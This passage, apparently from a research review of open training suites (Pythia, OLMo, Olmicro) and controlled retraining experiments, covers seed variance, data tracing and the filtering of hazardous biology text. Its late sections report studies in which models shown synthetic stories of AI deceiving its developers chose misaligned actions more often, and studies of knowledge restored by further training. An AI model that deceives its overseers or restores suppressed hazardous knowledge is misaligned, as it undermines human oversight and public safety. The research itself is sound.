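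In the same experiment, an effect can be consistent across seeds on one measure but change sign on another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether language models improve if they first train on artificial sequences of matching brackets. Across three seeds, the gain in average benchmark score was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, and the scores of models trained without the bracket sequences varied by 1.6 points. With only one seed, the researchers could have reported either a slight drop or a modest gain on BLiMP.

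Effects on particular answers are even harder to establish. Suppose an intervention changes a model's answers to 3% of questions. If two untreated models with different seeds already disagree on 37%, comparing one treated and one untreated model with different seeds can't show which changed answers come from the intervention. Rare behaviours raise the same difficulty. If a behaviour appears in three out of ten untreated models, a single treated model has a 70% chance of lacking it even if the intervention does nothing. If ten treated models all lack it, chance is an unlikely explanation, because that would happen only about 3% of the time if the intervention had no effect.

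### Learning phases and failed runs

The timing of learning varies less between seeds. Across sizes and seeds, scores began to move away from chance around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues call steps 1,000 to 10,000 the initial learning phase, when the models come to represent features such as parts of speech, and steps 10,000 to 100,000 the critical phase, when most of the performance gains occur. They also trained small classifiers to read linguistic information from the models at each checkpoint. The resulting curves correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 between model sizes, although any curves that rise early and then level off would correlate strongly.

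A second analysis used only the weights. The researchers described each checkpoint by 14 statistics, such as the average size and spread of the weights, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five successive states. Within each of the four smaller sizes, the timing of each move from one state to the next had a standard deviation of at most 3,500 steps across runs. Timing differed more between sizes, with the second move coming at about step 18,000 in the 160M models and step 42,000 in the 31M models. At 410M, the timing of most moves varied by more than 20,000 steps, even without the two outliers.

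Those outliers are the 410M runs with seeds 3 and 4. In both, the training loss suddenly jumped (a loss spike) and accuracy dropped sharply. The weight statistics became abnormal long before the scores did, and a regression on the sequence of states explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy among the ten 410M runs. However, two extreme runs out of ten can produce a figure that high almost by themselves. At 160M, the same method explained only 3%. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to make a reliable prediction, which is too late for stopping a bad run to save much training.

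When two models trained from scratch are compared, a failed run is a bigger problem than ordinary variation because it can look like a very large effect. If two runs in ten fail at this size, 36% of pairs will include at least one failed run. The true failure rate is uncertain because the estimate comes from only ten runs, and apart from these two, none of the 50 runs at this size or smaller stood out in the same way. The loss curve will usually show the failure, but researchers can't simply discard the failed run, because the intervention may have caused the instability. They need several runs per condition to find out whether it did.

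### Bias scores vary most

Gender bias scores varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues used three tests: sentence pairs on gender agreement, the gender items of CrowS-Pairs, and a measure of whether the model prefers words such as "man" or "woman" in simple templates. They suggest that the spread reflects unreliable benchmarks, with too few or badly written items, rather than real differences in bias.

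That is plausible but untested. One could check by comparing the spread with what random choices would produce. On a test of 300 sentence pairs, for example, the scores of models that chose at random would have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a much larger spread would need another explanation. The models may also really differ, since pronoun errors varied widely among the MultiBERTs, the BERT models that Sellam and colleagues trained with different seeds. Either way, a change in such a score from one pair of runs is weak evidence, which is another reason to be cautious about the size of the effect in Pythia's single-seed pronoun experiment.

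### Starting weights or data order?

Van der Wal and colleagues also released six 160M runs intended to separate the two things that a seed controls. Three were labeled as changing only the data, and three as changing only the starting weights. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the latter three did not use different starting weights, and trained two replacements that did.

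The error affects earlier conclusions. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) compared both sets of runs and suggested that data order may matter somewhat more than starting weights. But if the starting weights were the same in all three runs, we would expect those runs to be very similar. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge and colleagues, 2020) studied fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. It varied the two factors separately on four tasks and found that they contributed almost equally to the variation in scores. However, only the last layer had random starting weights in those experiments.

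Tang and colleagues used the corrected runs to test whether subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preference from seemingly unrelated data, requires the two models to share starting weights. Earlier work had suggested that it does, because it found no transfer between models with different starting weights. Tang and colleagues trained a "teacher" model to favour a particular animal, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those lists. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the typical rise over the matching control in those cases.

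| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer can occur without shared starting weights, but in this experiment it was much stronger with them, even after 300 billion tokens of training. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, the same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to harm the student's general language ability.

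### Rechecking findings from single runs

Other researchers have used the new seeds to test whether a pattern in the original Pythia models was an accident of seed 1234. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models assign a higher probability to the repeated name. At step 2,000, the original 160M model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, although its overall loss was falling. The dip appeared in all nine additional 160M runs they examined, with an average low point of 27.7%. Some of these runs were supposed to differ in their starting weights, so the number of independent confirmations is probably smaller than nine. They also found related reversals in two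 GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers had trained separately.

Nishida and colleagues asked which training texts move a model's weights towards their final values. In the 1.4B model, literary text was more prominent among the helpful examples early in training, and scientific and technical text later. They then compared three seeds each at 160M and 410M. Results were similar across seeds of the same size, except for one of the failed 410M runs, but differed between sizes. Late in training, scientific and technical text became more common among the least helpful examples at 160M and less common at 410M. With one run per size, this difference might have been due to chance. The repeated runs make it much more likely that it comes from the models' size or from settings that change with size.

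### Repeated runs at other sizes

The MultiBERTs have more seeds than PolyPythias, but they come in one size, and only five of the 25 runs have intermediate checkpoints. Fehlauer and colleagues found the later part of their pattern in the MultiBERTs too, even though the training task differs from Pythia's. The models first moved apart and then slowly became more alike. Stanford's ten GPT-2 runs, released in 2021, share Pythia's training task and have 600 checkpoints each, but they cover only two sizes, 124M and 355M.

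Much less material is public above 410M parameters. DataDecide, a 2025 suite for comparing training corpora, has three seeds and reaches 1 billion parameters. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds on 210 billion tokens each and analysed 21 checkpoints. According to van der Wal and colleagues, those checkpoints are not public, so outsiders can't use them to test new questions about seeds at that size.

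Some researchers repeat only the end of a large run. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) runs the last 10% of a 1.6B model's training three times, each time on a separate set of text. The average score over ten benchmarks stayed between 55.5 and 55.7, while one test of common sense ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. The three versions shared their starting weights and the first 90% of their training, so these figures probably understate how much complete runs with different seeds would vary.

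## What do the OLMo checkpoints and later open releases add?

Current language models train on trillions of tokens in several stages, each with its own data, and a property of the finished model may come from any of these stages. Pythia's training has only one stage. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has released three generations of larger models, called OLMo, and the later generations include data and checkpoints for every stage. Outsiders can therefore look for the stage in which a property appeared and rerun that stage with a change.

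### What "fully open" means

Most developers who share a model release only its final weights, which are enough to run the model or train it further, but not to repeat its training with a change. Heineman (2026), a researcher at Ai2, calls a model fully open if the developer publishes the weights, the intermediate checkpoints, a detailed recipe, all the data, the code to reproduce the model, and documentation. Ai2 also publishes training logs, so someone who replays part of a run can check whether the loss follows the original curve.

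Even then, researchers can't trace some causes. According to *Open and Shut*, Ai2 generated some of Olmo's mathematical training text with Alibaba's Qwen models and used reasoning examples from GPT-4, and the training data of those models isn't public. A researcher can remove such documents and retrain Olmo, but if Olmo learned a behavior from Qwen's text, outsiders can't search Qwen's training data for its source.

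### From OLMo to Olmo 3

The first OLMo models, released in 2024, have 1 and 7 billion parameters. For the second generation, OLMo 2, Ai2 trained 7B and 13B models on up to 5 trillion tokens and a 32B model on up to 6 trillion, according to Ai2's *Language models*. Ai2 also pretrained a 1B model on 4 trillion tokens, and it released thousands of OLMo 2 checkpoints. Olmo 3 followed in November 2025 at 7B and 32B. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the release as the complete "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint and dataset behind the finished models.

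Ai2 trains each Olmo 3 base model in three stages. Pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, code and other text. Mid-training adds 100 billion tokens, including some instructions and worked-out reasoning, to improve coding, mathematics and question answering. Long-context extension uses long documents (50 billion tokens for the 7B model and 100 billion for the 32B) so that the model can handle about 65,000 tokens at once.

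Post-training turns the base model into one that answers requests, usually in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to favour the preferred answer in each pair. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the successful attempts. Ai2 released one version for step-by-step reasoning (Think), one for short, direct answers (Instruct), and one trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model (RL-Zero).

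Each boundary between Olmo 3's training stages is a natural place to intervene. A researcher can keep the pretrained weights and change the mid-training data, or keep the base model and change the preference pairs. Pythia only allows changes to the text somewhere in one uniform stream. Olmo 3's later stages are also short, with mid-training accounting for less than 2% of the 7B model's tokens.

Olmo 3 is less useful than Pythia for comparing models across sizes, because its 7B and 32B models were trained differently. The 32B model had 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, somewhat less than the 7B, and twice as much long-context training. Ai2 also ran the 32B model's mid-training twice in parallel and merged the resulting weights, so the released base model isn't the final checkpoint of any single run.

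Each size also has only one full pretraining run. In a further test of subliminal learning, Tang and colleagues used four 1B OLMo-type models from the DataDecide suite, three with different seeds and one trained on another corpus. When students trained on resampled number sequences, 5% to 36% of the preference transfer remained, depending on the model. The lowest figure came from the default seed, the run most people would have used if there had been only one.

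### Training histories and retraining contrasts

A series of checkpoints shows when a property appeared in one run on one set of data. According to Ai2, OLMo models learn arithmetic before algebra, roughly in the order that schools teach them. Arithmetic may come first because it is easier, or because the training text contains more of it. The checkpoints alone can't distinguish these explanations. That would take a retraining contrast, in which someone resumes training from an early checkpoint with more algebra in the data and compares the result with a run on the original mix.

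The same problem arises at the boundary between two training stages. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to tell true statements from false ones. For Olmo 3 7B, the probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of pretraining, then to 0.105 after mid-training. Mid-training introduces curated text, but it usually also lowers the learning rate towards zero, which by itself tends to improve a model. A 30% drop over so few tokens suggests that the text was responsible, but confirming this would take a run that resumes from the end of pretraining with the same learning rates and number of tokens, on ordinary pretraining text. The 32B model's error also fell after pretraining, from 0.103 to 0.072 in the released base model, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't separate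 the effect of the text from that of the learning rate.

A model's learning history can also depend on the length of its training run. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared when models learn correct word forms with when their internal representations of words settle. They tested word forms with many comparisons, such as whether a model gives "books" a higher probability than "book" after "I love". Pythia's performance on word forms levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens, and its representations settled only after 100 billion. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 10 to 100 billion and about 2 trillion. They conclude that models learn word forms before meanings.

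However, their measure of meaning is similarity to the final checkpoint. In both families, the representations settled about a third of the way through the run, even though this took roughly 20 times as many tokens in Olmo 3. So the timing may reflect the length of the run and its learning rate schedule more than the amount of text a model needs to learn what words mean. Training the same model with a shorter schedule would test this.

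A checkpoint history is more useful for ruling causes out than for confirming them, because a training stage can't have created something that was there before it began. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examines how Olmo 3 judges sources at four points in post-training. On a scale where 0 means no sensitivity, the model's sensitivity to incoherent descriptions of a source's methods was 0.44 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.39 after DPO, and 0.61 after the last round of reinforcement learning. Its sensitivity to fabricated statistics was only 0.02 at the first of these points and 0.06 at the last. DPO and reinforcement learning therefore didn't cause the weakness with statistics. It is less certain that reinforcement learning caused the improvement with methods, because there is no comparison run that continued for as long on something else.

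Findings from one model family's training history may also not apply to other families. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, during post-training, Olmo 3's explanations of its own answers became more helpful for predicting its behaviour, but cautions that this pattern may be specific to Olmo 3.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) retrained part of OLMo 2 1B to find out how much a single document changes a model. They started from the checkpoint at the end of pretraining, with its optimizer state, and repeated the official 50-billion-token mid-training stage in its original order, with some documents inserted. To select these, they matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair. The insertions replaced about 0.2% of the training sequences. Ai2's own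 run from the same seed served as the control.

When previously unseen documents were inserted once, their average log-probability per token rose by 0.022 more than that of the partners left out, which makes each token about 2% more probable. Papers from arXiv, a repository of scientific preprints, gained 0.042 even when they were not inserted, probably because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. Insertion itself added only 0.023 for an arXiv paper, so comparing the two runs without the partners would have made the effect of a single paper look much larger than it was.

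Two further results depend on what Ai2 released. It had published this mid-training stage with three seeds, so Banaei and colleagues could replace the exact control with a run that used another data order. With that replacement, their test for whether a document had been in the training data kept 92% of its advantage over guessing. They also put both models through the full post-training recipe, and 89% of the average effect remained. The training history of one run couldn't have provided that figure, because it would not include results on the same documents from a model that had never trained on them.

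Other researchers have resumed training from OLMo checkpoints on modified text. Nadkarni and colleagues altered the pronouns. Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025) describes a study in which researchers added invented facts.

### Tracing a behaviour back to the data

Open data also lets researchers start with a behaviour and search for the training text that may have led to it. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match a model's output. Ai2 says this can help with checking facts and tracing expressions. A match shows where the model may have learned a phrase, but the model might have produced the same phrase without that passage.

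Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study of social reasoning by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty. They sampled 5.68 million of the about 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data, across 576 categories, and estimated how much each document had shaped the model's answers on four benchmarks. On SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about everyday social situations, the answers depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support and other writing about people. Answers on the other three benchmarks depended more on technical and scientific text.

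They then made Olmo 3 "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, and its SocialIQA score fell further than when it unlearned random literary documents. This is a causal test, but on a finished model. A model that had never trained on those documents might have learned the same skills from others among the 1.26 billion, and only retraining without them would show whether it did.

Retraining takes less compute in the preference stage. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, traced a harmful behaviour they call distractor-triggered compliance, which appeared in OLMo 2 during DPO. They ranked the preference pairs by how much each seemed to contribute to the behaviour. According to Goodfire, an interpretability company, the researchers then removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, or swapped the preferred and rejected answers in them, and repeated DPO from the same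 fine-tuned checkpoint. A third run repeated DPO on the unmodified data, a control that Pythia's pronoun experiment lacked. The retraining confirmed that the pairs helped cause the behaviour.

Goodfire later found stranger effects of training on Olmo 3's preference data, including one that nobody would have designed a benchmark to detect. According to Ai2 (2026), the training made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish.

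Retraining doesn't always confirm the results of tracing methods. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the mid-trained Olmo 3 7B by training only a small set of added weights. For several broad behaviours, they used four families of tracing methods to find the training examples that seemed most responsible, removed them, and fine-tuned again. Except for refusing requests, this often worked no better than removing examples at random. These behaviours may depend on so many examples that removing the top-ranked ones leaves plenty of others. Full fine-tuning might give a different result, but the experiment is a good reason not to treat a ranking of documents as evidence of cause until someone has retrained without the top-ranked ones.

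### Olmicro, a successor to Pythia

*Olmicro* (Park, 2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum that summarizes Ai2's technical report, gives several reasons for building a new suite. OLMo is expensive to retrain, and Pythia is too weak for many current questions. Pythia 12B solves fewer than 5% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Recent small models are much better, but most come without training data or checkpoints. Some, such as Google's small Gemma 3 models, were also trained using a larger teacher model, so a difference between two sizes may partly come from the teacher.

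Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five base models with the same design and recipe, on 30 November 2026. Pretraining the smallest takes only about a day on one eight-processor machine. Each model then goes through mid-training and long-context extension, and each of these stages adds 100 billion tokens regardless of model size. The last row of the table gives the two stages' combined share.

| | 275M | 450M | 810M | 1.4B | 2.7B |
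|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent + attention layers | 8 + 2 | 12 + 3 | 12 + 3 | 16 + 4 | 24 + 6 |
| Pretraining tokens | 423 billion | 754 billion | 1.42 trillion | 2.59 trillion | 5.07 trillion |
| Later stages, share of all tokens | 32% | 21% | 12% | 7% | 4% |

The largest difference from Pythia, shown in the second row, is how much text each model gets. Pythia gives every size the same amount, while Ai2 gave each Olmicro model 2,000 pretraining tokens per parameter, not counting parameters in the token embedding tables. Park puts this at about 100 times the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of training compute. From the smallest model to the largest, parameters and tokens both grow twelvefold. If the 2.7B model can do something that the 275M model can't, the reason may be its size, the extra text, or both.

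Checkpoints help only partly. A researcher could compare the finished 275M model with the 2.7B model after 423 billion tokens, when both have processed the same amount of text. But the small model's learning rate has fallen to zero, while the large model is only 8% of the way through pretraining and its learning rate is probably still high, which would put it at a disadvantage. A fairer test would be to resume training the large model from that checkpoint, lower its learning rate to zero, and then compare the two.

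The later training stages complicate comparisons between the final models in another way. These stages are the same length at every model size, so they make up almost a third of the smallest model's training but only 4% of the largest's. The checkpoints from the end of pretraining are therefore easier to interpret than the finished models for questions about size.

Olmicro also differs from Pythia in architecture. Every Pythia layer uses attention, which draws directly on all earlier tokens, but only one in five Olmicro layers uses it. The rest are recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet, which carry forward a fixed-size summary and update it with each token. This saves memory on long inputs, but an explanation of how Pythia's attention heads copy a name from earlier in a sentence may not apply to Olmicro. The recurrent layers also track word order, so Ai2 could leave out the separate position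 signals that most models need. The architecture therefore stays the same through all three stages, including long-context extension.

Ai2 designed Olmicro so that researchers can branch new training runs from its checkpoints. In Olmo 3, the optimizer's internal state carries over from one stage to the next. In Olmicro, the learning rate falls to zero at the end of each stage, and the next stage starts from the weights alone with a fresh optimizer. A researcher therefore needs only the weights to start a new mid-training run from any pretraining checkpoint. Ai2 also published the optimizer states for replaying training within a stage. It released shorter runs for comparing architectures under matched conditions, which it offers as another way to test design choices.

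The five models have 1,707 checkpoints in total. Ai2 saved one every 1,000 steps, except during long-context extension, when it saved one every 5,000 steps for all but the largest model. Pythia is still better for studying the very beginning of training. Its word forms begin to improve before 100 million tokens of training, or fewer than 50 steps, and its early checkpoints cover that period.

The new models are much more capable. On Ai2's own benchmarks, the average score rises from 27.4 for the smallest model to 56.5 for the largest, which is close to a trend fitted to the four smaller models. Even the 275M model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance. Ai2 also post-trained some of the models in its own tests but, according to Park, released neither those versions nor the code for making them. Anyone who wants to change the preference data in a published recipe still needs OLMo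 2 or Olmo 3.

### Other open releases

Ai2's *Olmo 3* notes that Stanford's Marin and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus also publish their weights, training data and code. Ettinger and colleagues count both among the releases whose intermediate stages outsiders can study. Researchers can use them to check whether a pattern in the OLMo checkpoints also occurs in other developers' models. But a comparison between Apertus 70B and Olmo 3 32B has the usual weakness of comparing unrelated models.

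K2 Horizon includes the largest model in these releases. IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released the six K2 Horizon models in September 2026 with their training data, code, methods and intermediate checkpoints, according to a Reuters report on CNA. The smallest is for devices such as smartwatches, and the largest has 375 billion parameters. Models for such different uses probably differ in more than size, so researchers should check which settings they share before treating them as a controlled series. Few outsiders can afford to resume training the 375B model, so most will only be able to study its training history.

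The table compares the releases researchers are most likely to use for controlled comparisons. Only DataDecide has many versions of the data.

| Suite | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Seeds per size | Data variants | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M–12B | about 300 billion at every size | 1 | 2, plus the altered pronouns | 154 per run |
| PolyPythias | 14M–410M | about 300 billion at every size | 10, with the original | 1 | 154 per run |
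| DataDecide | 4M–1B | up to 100 billion, rising with size | 3 | 25 | throughout training |
| OLMo 2 | 1B–32B | 4 to 6 trillion | 1, but 3 for mid-training at 1B | 1 | thousands in total |
| Olmo 3 | 7B and 32B | 5.5 to 5.9 trillion | 1 | 1 | throughout all stages |
| Olmicro | 275M–2.7B | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion, rising with size | 1 | 1 | 1,707 in total |

Above 1 billion parameters, Pythia's standard and deduplicated models are the only ones in the table that let researchers compare pretraining datasets without training a new model. The two versions differ in more than whether duplicates were removed, so researchers who want a cleaner comparison at that size have to train the second model themselves.

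## What has been learned by training billion-parameter models from scratch in pairs?

In a from-scratch pair, one model trains with the intervention from the first step, so no earlier training can mask its effect. Earlier training could mask the effect of Pythia's pronoun swap, which came late in training. Each from-scratch pair requires a second complete run, and three groups have trained such pairs with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

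*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training text to study memorization. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to hazardous biology. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount and kind of text about AI systems. All three drew most of their training text from DCLM, a filtered collection of English web pages.

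| | Wei and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues | Tice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1B and 8B | 6.9B | 6.9B |
| Training tokens | 100 or 500 billion | 550 billion | 550 billion, plus 5.5 billion in the models with added text |
| Main change | 79.9 million tokens inserted | up to 8.4% of pretraining documents removed | 9.3% of pretraining data removed, or about 1% added |
| What made room or filled the gap | trimmed the ends of sequences | repeated text, or harmless documents on related topics | repeated text |
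| Runs per condition | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Inserting text at random

Texts that occur often in a corpus may also be easy to predict, so counting copies in ordinary data can't show how much repetition contributes to memorization. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first searched the corpus for existing copies and removed 7,540 documents, so the counts would be accurate.

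The researchers inserted each text between two documents in a training sequence, then trimmed the sequence back to its usual length. Everything else stayed where it was. The insertions changed 1.67% of the sequences in the 100-billion-token corpus and 0.34% in the larger one. The standard and altered models therefore processed almost the same text in the same order, a much closer match than between Pythia's standard and deduplicated models.

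The eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1B and 8B parameters), two token counts (100 billion and 500 billion), and training with or without the insertions. The same texts are inserted into both corpora, so their share of the larger corpus is one-fifth their share of the smaller. For texts inserted the same number of times, the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion on nearly all tests. The 8B models memorized more than the 1B models. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how often a text occurs relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend diluting sensitive text in more data. A longer run also puts more training between copies, so forgetting may explain the effect.

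Six more 1B models received the insertions during only one half or one quarter of training. The finished model had not memorized the copies when they all came in the first quarter, but it memorized more when they all came in the last quarter than when they were spread through the run. Packing the copies into a quarter of the run also made them four times as dense, which may have increased memorization of the late copies but can't explain why the early ones were forgotten.

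In Pythia, a sequence's position in the training data made almost no difference to whether the model reproduced it exactly, but the model had probably trained on other copies elsewhere in the data. Wei and colleagues moved all the copies at once. Putting sensitive text early therefore seems to help only if no copies remain later in the data.

Random assignment also reduces the problem of having one run per condition. Within the same model, texts with zero copies are a control group for texts with four copies, and an unlucky run would tend to affect both groups. The estimated effect of repetition therefore depends much less on the seed than a comparison between two models does. The results on corpus size and timing compare different models, so they are more sensitive to the seed, although the pattern recurs across many kinds of text.

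Leaked test questions raised benchmark scores mostly through memorization. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, even a single copy of a test question in the training data raised accuracy on three benchmarks. Wei and colleagues needed the standard models to test whether this exposure had taught a general skill. They compared the altered and standard models on questions from the same benchmarks that neither had been trained on. Apart from small gains on two benchmarks, the altered models did no better, and on WinoGrande they did worse.

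Inserting many kinds of text in one run, as Bordt and Pawelczyk also do, saves money, but the insertions could influence one another. Wei and colleagues checked this by training three more 1B models, each with only one category of inserted text (copyright, privacy or test questions). Each model matched the combined model on the category it was trained with. Strong interference between the three categories is therefore unlikely, though one leaked benchmark could still affect another.

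The released models give other researchers a sound test for membership inference, the task of determining whether a document was in a model's training data. An earlier benchmark compared Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's cutoff date, so a method could succeed by detecting differences in date. Random insertion removes that clue. On the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens, four common methods scored 0.53 to 0.55 for book passages inserted once, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For passages inserted 64 times, they scored at least 0.98.

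The pairs are also useful for testing unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. The standard model never processed the text to be forgotten, so its performance is the target for unlearning. Wei and colleagues tried three unlearning methods, and none reached that target without also damaging the model's knowledge of similar texts that it was supposed to keep.

### Is the knowledge missing or only hidden?

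Developers can train a finished model not to reveal hazardous knowledge, but anyone with the weights can often restore that knowledge by training the model further. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that had never been trained on the relevant text would be harder to alter. They used Pythia 6.9B's architecture and trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training.

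Their simplest filter removed every document containing at least two of 6,178 listed terms. A more selective version passed those documents to a small classifier, which kept those it classified as harmless. They measured hazardous knowledge with a public test of harmless questions that serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. In one format, the model chose from four listed answers. In the other, the researchers presented each option separately and compared the probabilities the model gave them. Random guessing would score 25% in both formats.

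| Pretraining filter | Mid-training filter | Options shown | Options scored separately | General benchmarks, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list | Term list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list | Term list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Term list and classifier | Term list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Term list and classifier | Term list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

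All four filtered models fell to about chance when the options were scored separately. They stayed above chance when they could compare the options, possibly because some questions give away their answers. For example, always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain.

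The filter could also have removed exam-style text and left the models worse at taking tests. To check, the researchers trained the baseline and one filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points and the gap between them stayed at about 10, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered model's lower score.

Further training gave the clearest evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues took the unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of chosen material. This suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did. But the protection quickly failed when they trained the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the hazardous topic, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights. The filtered models' scores did not rise under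 the same training. These models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on the hazardous topic itself, over ten times what the researchers report for earlier safeguards.

Researchers could not have told from low scores alone whether knowledge was missing or hidden without a model that had never learned the material. Keeping the material out of training is still only a partial safeguard. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and no defence withstood further training combined with such passages.

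### What fills the gap?

If 9% of a model's corpus is filtered out, the model must either train on fewer tokens or train on other text instead. Training on fewer tokens would make the model weaker in general, so both filtering studies kept the total constant. The intervention therefore includes both the removal of the filtered text and the choice of what replaces it.

Tice and colleagues replaced the documents they filtered out with random documents from the remaining text, so 46.5 billion of their filtered model's 500 billion pretraining tokens were repeats. Random replacement also changes the mix of topics. If a filter removes mostly technology articles, the replacements will include more articles about sport and cooking. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the data. For mid-training with the classifier, they used replacement documents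 that contained listed terms but that the classifier had labeled harmless, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

Filters also remove harmless documents. On a labelled test set, the term list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. That share was probably much smaller in the pretraining data, where the term list alone removed 8.42% of documents, while a version of the classifier that removed only documents it scored as fairly likely to be hazardous removed 0.94%. If that classifier was roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents the term list removed were harmless.

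Adding the classifier to the term-list filter left more harmless biology documents in the pretraining data, yet the models lost about as much hazardous knowledge as those trained on data filtered with the term list alone. The removal of harmless documents is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of that loss.

Text on the same topic can also affect the scores. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with false information about the hazardous topic during mid-training, expecting the scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more sensitive to biology in general, which helped them use clues in the test.

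A stronger control would remove an equal share of random documents and fill the gap in the same way. Any remaining difference between the models would then come from which documents the filter chose, though some of those would still be harmless. Trhlik and colleagues were able to run this kind of control because their models were small. At 6.9 billion parameters, the control would require another full training run, which Tice and colleagues put at about 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours.

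### Does text about AI change how a model behaves?

Web text contains many stories and discussions of AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. Tice and colleagues tested whether a model learns from such text how an AI assistant is expected to behave. Their baseline started from the unfiltered pretrained model that O'Brien and colleagues had released, which saved them one long training run. They pretrained one model on data with most discussion of AI removed, and two more on the full data plus about 1% synthetic documents. In one model's synthetic documents, AI systems facing high-stakes decisions chose the action their developers would want (the aligned action), while in the other's they chose a misaligned action, such as deceiving their developers.

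The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. For 2,671 of them, the researchers had generated documents about similar situations, an average of about 2,800 of each kind per scenario. They held out the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any post-training.

| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-out scenarios |
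|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison. Both models trained on the same number of added tokens about similar situations, and the documents differed mainly in what the AI chose to do. The two models differ by 42 points on the scenarios with matching documents and by 34 on the others. Comparisons with the baseline are less clean because these models also had extra tokens, synthetic text and a reshuffled data order.

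Simple memorization of the documents is unlikely to explain the results, because the scenarios were held out. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the questions, so the aligned answers may share a style that training made the model more likely to choose. Choosing between two printed options is also very different from acting on them, as Tice and colleagues acknowledge.

The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned is weaker. The filter removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI along with the unfavourable, so the drop from 45% to 31% can't be attributed to removing the unfavourable discussion. The filtered model may have learned too little about AI to have clear expectations. Adding documents about misaligned AI raised the rate only from 45% to 51%, and not at all on the held-out scenarios. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the rise could reflect weaker preferences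 rather than a preference for misaligned actions.

### How much could be luck?

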